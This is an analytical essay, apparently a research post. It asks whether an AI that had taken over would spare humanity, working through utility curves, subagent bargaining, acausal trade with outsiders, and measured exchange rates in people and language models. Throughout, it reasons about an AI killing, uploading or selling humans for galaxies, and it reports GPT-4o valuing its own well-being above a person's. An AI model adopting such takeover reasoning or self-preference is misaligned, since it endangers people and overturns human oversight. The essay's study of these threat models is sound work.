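with the weights adding up to 1. The logarithm of this product is the sum of α_i·ln(x_i), so the parties choose as if every goal had logarithmic returns. At the best division, one more star must add equally to every term, which means that α_i/x_i is the same for everybody. Each party therefore gets x_i = α_i·R, a constant share of whatever there is. Economists use the same formula, under the name Cobb–Douglas preferences, for a single shopper who always spends the same percentage of their income on each good. If a good doubles in price, this shopper buys half as much of it and spends the same.

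Unlike a sum, a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. An AI with exact Cobb–Douglas preferences would therefore give up any number of galaxies to keep at least a few people alive, however small the exponent on human survival. This protection is much stronger than anyone in this debate expects, and it comes from the formula rather than from evidence about AIs. A more cautious version would give the AI another source of value that could substitute for people.

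Survival may also be all or nothing, and then there is nothing to divide. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, which explains Garrabrant's ideas, points out that parties who maximise a product may prefer a lottery to any single action. Say a subagent with weight α wants only that people live, while the others want stars and would lose a fraction ε if people lived. If the AI spares people with probability p, the product is p^α·(1 − p·ε)^(1−α), and it is largest when

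p = α/ε

or when p is 1, if α is greater than ε. With a weight of a billionth or more and a delay that loses a billionth, people are certain to live. With a weight of a trillionth, they have one chance in a thousand. An AI that maximised a sum would never do this, because a lottery between two options can't score higher than the better of them.

One of Garrabrant's examples shows how a bargain could go wrong for humans. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California, which Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob accepts Atlanta in that case because he does so well if he gets the job.

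The subagent that cares about people is in Bob's position if the AI's subagents make their deal before they know how much they can reach. It counts a future in which people live as a success whether the AI has one galaxy or 4 billion, while the others get nearly all their value from futures with billions of galaxies. So the obvious bargain protects people if the AI's reach turns out to be small and lets the others do what they want if it turns out to be large. If q is the probability the subagents give to the large case, the kind subagent needs α·q to be at least ε to be sure of saving people there. It therefore needs twice as much weight as before if q is one half, and a thousand times as much if q is one in a thousand. An AI that already knew astronomy would give q a high value, so its kind subagent would need little extra weight.

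It isn't clear that a mind would keep bargaining with itself as it became more capable. John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if a group and each of its members have consistent preferences over gambles, and the group goes along with anything all its members agree on, then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Alice and Bob violate one of his conditions, independence, which requires that adding the same chance of California to both options not change which one they prefer. The usual argument for independence is that people who violate it can be exploited. Once Bob has lost the job, for example, you could offer to let the couple pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay, because they still stand by their plan. If he is right, an AI could keep bargaining with itself without anyone being able to drain its resources,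 though that doesn't mean training would produce such an AI.

### What training on human data might produce

The first commenter thinks that relative caring describes some of what people do and fits a parliament of subagents well, but fits "generic RL agents" badly. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a system so that it earns more reward, and a textbook RL agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards. If training made an AI into an agent of this kind, with reward for each additional unit of something, the peaches and apples example would describe it fairly well.

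Developers first train language models to predict human text, though, and then use reinforcement learning to reward them for things like writing code that passes its tests. The code either passes or it doesn't, and no training task lets a model choose between one galaxy and a billion. A model with an η of 0 and one with an η of 1 could earn identical rewards and differ only in what they would do with the universe. Reinforcement learning may push models towards valuing more of whatever earned reward, but the rewards don't determine how that value grows for amounts larger than any in training.

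Training on human text might instead give AIs some preference for human survival. The commenter who thought an AI would swap humanity for one more solar system of computers also expects most AIs to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because people are so central to their training data. In Greenblatt's terms, that would be a slight preference, not slight caring.

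Greenblatt thinks something stronger, a small preference for respecting what existing intelligent beings want, is reasonably likely to appear even if developers make no serious alignment effort beyond what is commercially convenient. A reader objected that very few possible minds would have this preference, and he replied that humans ended up with it anyway. The reader thought this was generalising from a single example, and said we shouldn't expect an AI to share any specific human value unless we can explain how it would develop that value. Learning from human text is a partial explanation, since a model that predicts people well must represent how they trade one thing against another. But a model can represent humans as giving a fixed share to what they care about without making its own decisions that way.

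Even an AI that inherited a bundle of human motives might not keep the bundle intact. Shards are the separate drives that training builds into a mind. In *ricraz's Shortform*, ricraz writes that ordinary human moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into "highly-consequentialist utilitarian subagents". If something similar happened in an AI, the part of it that cared about people could end up caring about total welfare. That part might keep its full share of the galaxies but use all of it to create new happy minds, leaving nothing for slowing down to save the people alive now.

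The erratic AIs that worry Levin don't fit any of these models. In one of his examples, the results of a high-energy physics experiment upset an AI's understanding of the world so badly that it decides to kill everyone, at great loss and risk to itself. An AI like that has no stable η, and a fixed share would be no safer than a fixed amount.

In the later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs will themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive at about 35%, though he said he didn't really know. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth is enough for a delay of about six months. A reader who had gone back over the argument thought that survival through the AI's own kindness shouldn't be more than about 25% likely, and personally put it much lower. The main reason was uncertainty about how an AI's values would be structured. An AI might give people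 a fraction of its resources, or it might choose the best use for each block of resources separately and never use any on people. Because sparing humans takes few resources, a small share is more likely to be enough if the AI thinks in shares, but this doesn't make the AI more likely to think that way.

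## Other uses of the same resources, and outsiders who would pay

An AI could set aside a billionth of its resources for humans, or for something like them, and still give nothing to the people now alive. Greenblatt estimates that such a share would be enough to spare them, but other things may compete for it. The closest competitor may be something the AI wants for almost the same reasons it wants humans, but slightly more.

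### Near substitutes

Soares raised this problem in 2023 in the comments on his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano had argued there that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Soares doubted it, writing that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. He thought an agent could easily withhold even a trillionth of its resources from something if a better, closely related use was available.

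The peaches and apples example also applies within the small share. If the AI gets nine points for each star it gives to humanlike beings of its own design, and eight for each star it gives to existing people, the whole trillionth goes to the designed beings. The AI can also build those beings whenever it likes, while the people now alive need it to slow down at the start. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes suggested that even a fake that takes few resources to make might be enough, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

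Christiano replied that the kindness he meant concerns particular creatures. People care a little whether actual cows get what they want. If they only liked the look of cows, specially designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy them better. An AI with that kind of care for humans would gain nothing from replacing humanity with an improved imitation, because the people it cared about would be dead. He also thought that most people would try something else if they found that their help appalled the creatures they were helping. Some utilitarians might "help" humans in a way most of us would find as bad as murder, but he considered that unusual.

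Soares answered that "what existing creatures want" still has many readings. For example, an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He doubted that an AI would settle on the reading humans would choose. But the exchange moved him a little towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and warp them in a direction it prefers, instead of killing them.

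Another commenter there tested Christiano's premise using the example of chickens. The commenter would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt the same way about us might let everyone now alive live out their lives but see no reason for more humans to exist afterwards.

### A trillion chances to be kind

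Christiano's argument that messy preferences give an AI more chances to be kind can be put in numbers. If a mind has a trillion separate preferences of equal strength, one kind preference is enough to make it a trillionth kind. Suppose each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then

1 − (1 − 10^−12)^(10^12)

or about 63%. The independence does most of the work. If all trillion preferences grew out of a thousand traits, each of which training made kind or didn't, the chance would fall to one in a billion. Christiano recognised this, since he said the argument gets stronger the less the preferences are correlated. He added that a trillionth of kindness is too small a handicap for selection to remove.

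He also disputed Yudkowsky's explanation of human kindness. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents that made us kind, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another, and concludes that aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems almost none. Christiano argues instead that if many unrelated accidents each pushed humans towards kindness, kindness can't be very strange, and other minds will have accidents of their own. For example, AIs learn by imitating humans, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

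Christiano did find one argument on Yudkowsky's side compelling. Evolution shaped our kindness while our ancestors weren't very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smart. He thought this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind were a real disadvantage in it, in which case enough training would eventually do so.

### Crowding by other small preferences

Raemon, who argued with Greenblatt about delay, thought the dispute between Soares and Christiano was unresolved and had opened a thread about it, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* In his comments on Redwood Research's notes, he described two ways an AI could care about people and still not save them.

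An AI might care about an enormous number of things as much as it cares about us. If it divides its resources evenly among N equally strong preferences, each gets 1/N. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of its resources, so the human share exceeds that loss only if N is below 60 billion. An AI could have more preferences than anyone could list. If it wanted one of every possible kind of mind, for example, humanity would be one of far more than 60 billion kinds sharing its resources.

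Some of those other preferences would help us, though. An AI that also cared slightly about whales, coral reefs or old buildings could protect them with the same pause in its industry, so each preference would need to justify only part of the loss. The preferences that compete with a preference for our survival are for things the AI can make later and elsewhere, or for a different use of the Earth. The commenter who gave the example of peaches and apples pointed out that an AI acting on small motives might equally want to "optimize" the Earth for economic growth, beauty or obedience to law, and kill everyone as a result. Greenblatt replied that an AI could destroy the Earth and still keep people alive using few resources. That is true if the AI wants the planet, but not if it wants to replace the people.

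Raemon's other AI chooses the best use for each block of resources separately, and it always prefers some other use of a spare solar system to saving us. In terms of the earlier rule, w ≥ v·c, it is a linear AI that values all of humanity at less than a star. But keeping people alive takes far less than a solar system, so an AI could value us at less than a star and still find that keeping us alive was the best use of the little matter we need.

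Small preferences could also be cruel. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, and thought they might prefer a quick death to the combined result of such desires. Christiano accepted that an AI might have cruel preferences too, since he claimed only that complete indifference is unlikely. Someone answering in Raemon's thread objected that a "sliver of kindness" inherited from humans is compatible with anything on the spectrum from Buddha to Stalin, and asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat.

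### What a living person displaces

One commenter started from the mass a person needs and estimated that one second of one person's life displaces about 10^39 operations. The multiplication is right, and so is the comparison with 3 billion years of present-day computing, provided the world's computers together perform about 10^22 operations per second.

But computers need power as well as matter. At the commenter's 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, 10 million kilograms of computer would use the whole output of a star, which on Bostrom's figures supports 10^42 operations per second. The estimate allots that much matter to only 1,250 people, and the Earth alone has several hundred million billion times as much. An AI in this position would run out of power long before it ran out of matter, so it would lose almost nothing by leaving people the matter they need.

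The AI would lose the power people use. On Bostrom's figures, a joule is enough for about 2.6×10^15 operations. A person whose food grows under lamps uses about 10 kilowatts, which could otherwise run about 2.6×10^19 operations per second. The commenter's figure is about 3×10^19 times as large. Computers far more efficient than Bostrom assumed would raise the number of operations lost, and nobody knows how efficient an advanced AI's computers would be.

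How much this matters depends on how the AI values computation. If it values every operation equally, it will replace a person unless it values that person's life at more than 2.6×10^19 operations per second. If its value is logarithmic in computation, only the share it gives up matters. Feeding everyone under lamps would take about one part in 2×10^33 of the output of the stars in reach, if they were all like the Sun, whether measured in joules or operations. In either case, the month of delay at the start is a far greater loss than feeding everyone.

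The same 10 kilowatts would also run about 260 digital minds, at 10^17 operations per second each. Anyone who thinks a digital mind matters as much as a living person may see that as a good reason to make the swap. One reader of the 10^39 estimate said that, if it was right, they would probably prefer a universe without biological humans on reflection, and that many others probably would too. They called the thought "kind of heretical" but weren't convinced it was wrong.

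### Counting everyone who could exist

An AI might therefore let people die because its concern extends to every being that could exist. Another commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* expected kindness to change in this way as a mind grows more powerful and revises its own values. The commenter thought they might themselves come to give beings alive in 2022 no priority over others that could have been. Christiano didn't believe that humans, given time to reflect, would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings.

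Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its development away from results that horrified it. The first commenter answered that the result would horrify others but not the AI. They said they were horrified that many people in effective altruism, after reflection, sincerely endorse hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering.

The losses from delay are extreme if possible people count. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites an estimate that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain 10^36 lives if they are biological and 10^45 if they are digital. An AI that simply added up lives would not wait, because a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 3×10^25 possible biological lives or 3×10^34 digital ones for every person now alive.

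Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. To extend it to people who reject utilitarianism, they offer a stakes-sensitivity argument, which concerns two kinds of limit on the duty to do good. A side-constraint forbids certain acts, such as killing, even when the results would be better. A personal prerogative allows people to favour their own lives and projects. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives are comparatively minor. They then argue that our most important decisions today, such as how to spend money on doing good, meet all these conditions.

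An AI that accepted this argument as written would have no reason to kill anyone. Killing everyone violates about as serious a side-constraint as there is. Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that their argument doesn't justify atrocities, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. A patient AI could do so by waiting a month. Greaves and MacAskill also measure "near-best" as a proportion of the most good available, so a delay that loses one part in 60 billion is still near-best. Only an AI that insisted on the very best option would have to refuse the delay.

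A less strict version of their principle is more dangerous. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that moderate deontologists allow even the most serious moral rules to be broken when enough is at stake. An AI with this view might refuse to kill a person for a star but kill everyone for a quarter of a galaxy. Its respect for human life would then behave like a fixed weight, even though the AI thought of it as a moral rule.

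Some philosophers reject adding up losses across people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make the passengers slightly late. She thinks the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, because no single passenger loses anything comparable to what the man would lose. An AI that treated people's lives this way would give them priority over any number of minor losses to others.

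Curran uses this against longtermism. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten people, or halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million. The second option saves 50 people on average, but she argues that the ten have much stronger claims, since each will die without help while each of the 100 million faces a tiny risk. She thinks the same applies to most efforts to help the far future, because we can rarely influence it with much confidence.

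Much of this reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI that has taken over. Such an AI could be nearly certain that waiting a month would lose the lives that a quarter of a galaxy could hold. Curran makes an exception for actions that affect the far future with high probability, such as leaving money in trust. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that future people have claims on us just as living people do. If they do, each possible person stands to lose a whole life, which is comparable to what each of us stands to lose, and views that add up comparable claims would favour the possible people.

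People now alive are safer if people who never exist have no complaint. Philosophers discuss this as part of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who comes into existence as well as how well off they are. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines the stakes-sensitivity argument in light of this problem. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, even though climate policy also changes which people are born. That supports caring how well future people live, but a month's delay would mean that some people never live, and it is less clear that this wrongs anyone. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* claims that never living can matter for those people's sake. We have reason not to create a miserable life, out of concern for the person who would live it, so we should likewise have reason to create a happy one.

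Greaves and MacAskill also argue that refusing to add up small benefits would rule out too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other individual, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that their examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. The AI's case does, since it can identify everyone it would kill. Heikkinen traces the conflict to the principle that high stakes override other considerations, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against the anti-aggregative views than to accommodate them.

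Even an AI with Curran's views might put people at some risk. She imagines a flight path over an island whose one inhabitant would face a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. She thinks the convenience to many passengers can justify that risk, and that a theory forbidding it would be unworkably cautious. An AI that reasoned this way wouldn't kill everyone for a galaxy, but it might accept a very small chance of killing everyone to benefit a great many others.

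### Payment from outside

So far the case for human survival has relied only on the AI's own preferences. Greenblatt thinks the preferences of outsiders who would trade with the AI to keep humans alive may matter more. When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade and how much from the AI's own kindness, he guessed 60% trade and 40% kindness, without much confidence.

The simplest kind of trade is with aliens. An AI that spread through space might meet a civilisation that cared about humans and would reward it for having kept them alive. The AI would have to decide to keep humans alive long before the meeting, so it would be acting on a guess about who it might meet.

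In acausal trade, two parties cooperate without ever communicating. A distant civilisation, too far away to exchange signals with the AI, might work out how AIs of this kind reason and build some of the things they want, but only on behalf of those that spare the people who made them. If the AI can predict that the civilisation will do this, it has a reason to spare us. The civilisation might be human, in a branch of history where people built an AI that did what they wanted. *Acausal normalcy*, another forum post, discusses how the two parties could reason about each other by writing proofs, which takes far less computation than simulating each other in full. One reader compared this with evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents cooperate only with others whose decisions are linked to their own.

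Even an AI that sees no point in bargaining with strangers could have a selfish reason to spare humans. Somebody who cares about humans might run simulations of AI takeovers and reward the AIs that spare people, and the AI might be unable to tell whether it was in one. Greenblatt says it is unclear how this works out.

Payment would change the comparison for an AI that cares only a fixed amount. With a payment worth P points and a probability π that the AI actually receives it, a linear AI spares people if

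w + π·P ≥ v·c

The example AI loses 25 billion stars by waiting a month, and its weight on human survival justifies giving up only 8 million. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that outsiders will compensate it, the compensation has to be worth about 25 galaxies. A civilisation with 4 billion galaxies would be giving up one part in 160 million of them.

But someone would have to want to make that payment, and civilisations that care about humans face the same competing uses as the AI. Twenty-five galaxies could instead support an immense number of happy people at home. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that nearly everyone, including humans in other branches of history, would have better things to spend their resources on than saving us. But he argues that a tiny fraction of them spending a non-trivial fraction of their resources could be enough, and he considers it very likely that some powerful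 beings care about this sort of thing.

Besides his later estimate of 35% for AIs that care enough themselves, Greenblatt put the chance that trade would be reason enough to keep humans alive at about 75%. The 75% assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that no one offers more for some other outcome. If both conditions held and the two reasons were independent, at least one would apply about 84% of the time, close to the 85% he gives in the notes. If the conditions had only an even chance of holding, the figure would be about 59%. The two reasons aren't independent, though. Raemon pointed out that both depend on how natural kindness is, and Greenblatt agreed that if humans on reflection wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against both.

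Soares has acknowledged since 2023 that distant aliens might buy copies of us. In his exchange with Christiano, he considered adding a note to his claim that everyone would die, saying that somebody might later simulate the dead. He didn't find the possibility very comforting or think such outcomes especially likely. He also said most people would count the destruction of their bodies as death even if a copy of their brain survived.

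### What the payers would want

Raemon thinks trade has less than a 50% chance of saving us from something like death, and says that only his uncertainty about the whole model keeps him from going below 1%. He compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible reward is so great. The standard objection to the wager is that there might be many gods who want different things. Similarly, some outsiders might pay for humans to live freely in their own star system, while others might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage to one that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Others might be intellectually curious about us without caring how we felt. He suspects that even the kind ones might treat us more as we treat trees than as we treat dogs.

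Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans about as bad as killing them. He also thinks some outsiders might pay the AI *not* to do things that people consider as bad as death. But he notes that someone might threaten to harm humans and pay the AI to carry out the threat, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

Many of these wishes are compatible. An AI can sell a stored copy of humanity to a collector, keep the original people alive for someone who cares about their freedom, and collect both payments. The wishes conflict only if a buyer wants the living people gone, or if nobody offers enough to make up for the delay that keeping people alive would cause. In the second case, the AI might scan as many people as it could without slowing down and let everyone die.

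Raemon thinks storage would also appeal to the AI because it keeps its options open. When the AI has to choose, it won't yet have built the vast computers it might need to work out who is out there and what they would pay. If it stores a copy, it can rebuild the people, and even the solar system, for a later buyer. It loses only buyers who insist that the original people never stopped living, which Raemon finds a strangely specific thing to want. Greenblatt thinks it quite natural to avoid uploading people against their will when they regard it as death, especially since keeping them physically alive takes few extra resources. Another commenter pointed out that many religious people would prefer a painless death to being uploaded and traded to aliens for a zoo.

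## Exchange rates measured in people and in language models

No existing AI could trade humanity for galaxies, so evidence about small weights has to come from agents that exist now. People are the usual example, because Christiano and Greenblatt both point out that humans care a little about creatures that can do nothing for them. Language models are more direct evidence, since powerful future AIs may well descend from them. Researchers have measured exchange rates in both people and language models.

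### What people spend on weaker beings

Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which is right, since world output is a little over $100 trillion a year. He thought most societies would spend far more than that on any of a long list of goals. He also argued against Soares that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, which is more than about $100 million a year, though cows would get only a small part of it. Anyone confident that an AI will give such creatures less than a trillionth is therefore predicting that it will be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we can observe.

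Actual spending is well above both figures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2020 that the world had been spending $78 billion to $91 billion a year on biodiversity. That is about a thousandth of world output, or a thousand times Christiano's millionth. Much of this money also buys things people want for themselves, such as clean water. But the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity in England and Wales, alone spends over £100 million a year, roughly a millionth of world output, though many of the animals it rescues are pets, which people already like.

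The OECD also estimated that governments spend around $500 billion a year on support that may harm biodiversity. This is consistent with Christiano's view that humans would kill cows for a meaningful gain but not for an arbitrarily small one. But it means that the share of spending devoted to protecting something is a poor measure of how well it is protected. An AI could spend a thousandth of its resources on people while the rest of its industry made the Earth uninhabitable.

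A thousandth is also the share at humanity's present wealth. For an AI with galaxies, we would need to know how the share changes as an agent gets richer. Economists measure this with the income elasticity, the percentage by which someone's payment rises when their income rises by 1%. It is 0 for fixed-amount caring and 1 for fixed-share caring. It is also the same number as η in the earlier formula for diminishing returns. The most an agent will give up is roughly its weight divided by the value of one more unit, or

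w/V′(R) = (w/k)·R^η

so the payment grows with the η-th power of the stakes.

Evidence about people is mixed. Americans have given about 2% of national output to charity since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled, so the share looks fixed. But most of that money goes to churches, schools and other human causes. Jacobsen and Hanley (2009) pooled 46 surveys from six continents and found that people in richer countries say they would pay more to conserve biodiversity, but a smaller share of their income (an income elasticity below 1).

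Even a small gap between η and 1 matters a great deal when an agent's resources grow enormously. Suppose an agent starts with 20 trillion watts, which is nearer to humanity's present power use than Ord's 12 trillion, and gives a thousandth of it to weaker beings. It then grows until it has the stars of 4 billion galaxies, which increases its power by about 34 orders of magnitude. If η is 0.9, the share it gives falls about 2,400-fold, but is still far more than it would lose by waiting a month to save us. If η is 0.5, it would wait about two thousandths of a second. The break-even value of η for a month's wait is a little under 0.8. We shouldn't expect η to stay constant over such a range, but the calculation shows that human generosity at present wealth is compatible with the agent either waiting a month to save us or refusing to.

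### Birds in oil ponds

In a well-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read that either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds would otherwise die. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. People would pay only about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, an example of scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect.

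A similar test used three American wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and again showed no significant difference in what people would pay. That test is weaker because the largest area was less than twice the size of the smallest.

Both belong to a dispute over contingent valuation, the practice of asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Governments wanted to use it to set damages for oil spills, and Exxon, whose tanker had spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, paid for critical research. A panel that advised the US government recommended that such surveys test whether answers vary with quantity. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to the critics, Richard Carson disputed the claim that few proper tests existed outside the work of Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and counted over 30 with independent samples. Studies in this literature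 usually find that people are willing to pay more for a larger quantity, but much less than in proportion.

The dispute has never been fully settled. Desvousges, Mathews and Train later tested whether payments add up, meaning that people pay as much for a whole programme as for its parts bought one after another. Whitehead (2024) still disagreed with them, accepting one mistake in his earlier criticism but saying that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged.

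The shoppers' answers may also be more reasonable than they look. The questionnaires described even 200,000 birds as about 2% of the population, so someone who cared about the fraction of birds saved would have seen three small fractions. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity*, a forum post about this kind of result, adds that 50 rescued birds might soon breed until they filled their niche, in which case saving 5,000 would achieve little more. The commenter also notes that nobody has established how sensitive self-described utilitarians are to quantity. They would be the most useful people to test, because they claim to have linear values, under which vast resources could outweigh a small weight on human survival.

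Scope neglect doesn't show whether people care by fixed amounts or by fixed shares. The two differ in what happens when the payer gets richer, and the experiment varied the number of birds, not the shoppers' wealth. Scope neglect does matter for the curve V, the value an AI places on its other goals. If an AI valued galaxies as the shoppers valued birds, 4 billion galaxies would be worth only about 60% more to it than one, and losing a few of them would matter little to it. But if it valued people the same way, it would be nearly as happy to save a few thousand as to save everyone.

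### Lives against lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to find out what language models value by making them choose between possible events. They wrote 500 short descriptions, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and had the models compare two at a time by answering "A" or "B". One pair was saving OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They tested 23 models, the newest from 2024.

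To turn the choices into numbers, they used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x gets an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for the model's answers varying from one attempt to the next. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the values are equal, Φ gives one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. A computer searches for the values that best match all the recorded choices.

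The fit was better for more capable models. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and then z to x less than 1% of the time. The value they assigned to a gamble was also close to the average value of its possible results, as it would be for an agent that maximises expected value.

For exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as some number of lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

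U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

separately for each X. Two quantities are equivalent when their U values are equal. On this measure, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

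These rates compare lives with lives and well-being with well-being. The debate about galaxies is about the rate between human lives and the AI's own goals, so the comparison with GPT-4o's own well-being comes closest. It suggests that a model can rank its own interests above a person's even after developers have trained it to be helpful and harmless. It doesn't measure how many stars a person is worth to the model, and a 2024 chatbot may not have a stable rate between the two.

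The logarithm matters more here than the national rankings, because it means that going from 10 lives to 20 is worth as much as going from one billion to two billion. GPT-4o's curves for well-being have the same shape, including, it seems, the curve for its own well-being, which is some evidence that η is near 1 for something the model wants for itself. But the logarithm is less reassuring when applied to people. Going from one survivor to all 8 billion is about 23 steps on a natural-log scale, and saving only 1% of humanity covers 18 of them. If saving the other 99% took much longer, an AI might leave them.

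Thurstone's method measures how consistently a model picks one option over another, which can depend on how easily the model tells two numbers apart. People distinguish 10 from 20 more easily than 1,010 from 1,020. A model with a similar tendency could produce a logarithmic curve even if it valued every life equally. The gambles partly address this problem, because an agent with truly logarithmic values would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 1 person or 10,000. Testing such gambles over lives, at many sizes, would measure η better than the curve alone. Mazeika and colleagues also left out of their published rates any entity that the curve fitted badly.

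They also measured how GPT-4o trades off the present against the future. They offered it $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and found that the value it placed on money fell hyperbolically with delay, as it often does for humans. The value after a time t was roughly proportional to 1/(1 + rt), for some constant r. This curve falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so an agent that followed it would care little about a month's delay to something distant. Waiting an extra month for a galaxy a billion years away would lose only about one part in 12 billion of its value. This is much milder than discounting by a fixed percentage each year. However, we can't confidently extrapolate from choices about dollars over five years to a billion years.

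### How stable are the rates?

Mazeika's team tested whether the results depended on how the questions were presented. They asked the questions in seven languages, changed the punctuation and the option labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave closely correlated values each time.

A high correlation across many outcomes is weaker support for an exchange rate than it sounds. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate between them is

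exp( (b₁ − b₂)/a )

and because the gap between b₁ and b₂ is inside an exponential, small errors in it become large errors in the rate. A shift of 0.7a doubles or halves the rate, and a shift of 2.3a multiplies or divides it by ten. A model's overall ranking could barely change while ten American lives for one Japanese life became five or twenty. If the slopes differ, there isn't a single rate at all. A good with twice the slope of another becomes worth a hundred times as many units of it whenever its own quantity rises tenfold.

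Forcing a choice also hides indifference. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to pick whichever option was labeled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, tended to pick "B". Mazeika's team argue that this is how models express a tie, and averaging over both orders of the options improved the fit. But near-ties are the important cases for a small weight, and the method has the least information about them.

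The role a model is given can matter more than the wording of the question. When Mazeika's team told a model in one sentence to answer as a particular American politician, the values it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Few people would say that the model holds both sets of values, but its ordinary assistant character might be a role too.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which a model works shifts how it ranks countries, and on that basis questions whether a model has stable values of its own. The follow-up experiment collects a separate set of choices in each context, covering 50 outcomes in six domains, including the model's own shutdown and replacement, to test whether the cardinal exchange rates shift too. Mazeika's check used one kind of context, irrelevant software code, and a model's job or audience might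 affect its answers more. If the weight on human survival also depended on context, the role an AI had when it made a decision would matter a great deal.

A model may not act on its preferences, even when they are stable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) starts from the same kind of forced choices, with outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a named country from terminal illness, or saving 60 giant pandas from dying. It then makes an outcome depend on the model's success at an unrelated task. If a model's values work as people's do, it should do better when success leads to an outcome it rated highly. For each combination of model, task and type of outcome, the experiment samples 75 comparisons between a highly rated outcome and a poorly rated one. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika's team had already found that the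 largest models picked their top-rated option in free-form answers only a little over 60% of the time.

Greenblatt defined slight caring by what an AI will actually give up, and a model that reliably picks "people survive" on a questionnaire gives up nothing by doing so. On the evidence so far, current models show something closer to what he called a slight preference.

Stated preferences are also easy to change. Mazeika's team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Developers could presumably raise a model's stated weight on human survival in the same way. Other experiments have looked at whether such a change would carry over to a model's conduct over long projects.

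### Two goals over a hundred steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple 100-step text simulations. In the simulation closest to the question here, the model could harvest up to ten units of resources in each step and divide them between two objectives. The instructions explained that each further unit for an objective earned less reward than the last. The best plan was to keep the two totals about equal.

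Both models often began sensibly and then put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for the first few steps, drifted towards the first objective, and from the eleventh step gave it all ten units at every step. It finished with 1,076 units for the first objective and 154 for the second. If the rewards were logarithmic, one more unit at the end would have added about seven times as much reward for the second objective as for the first.

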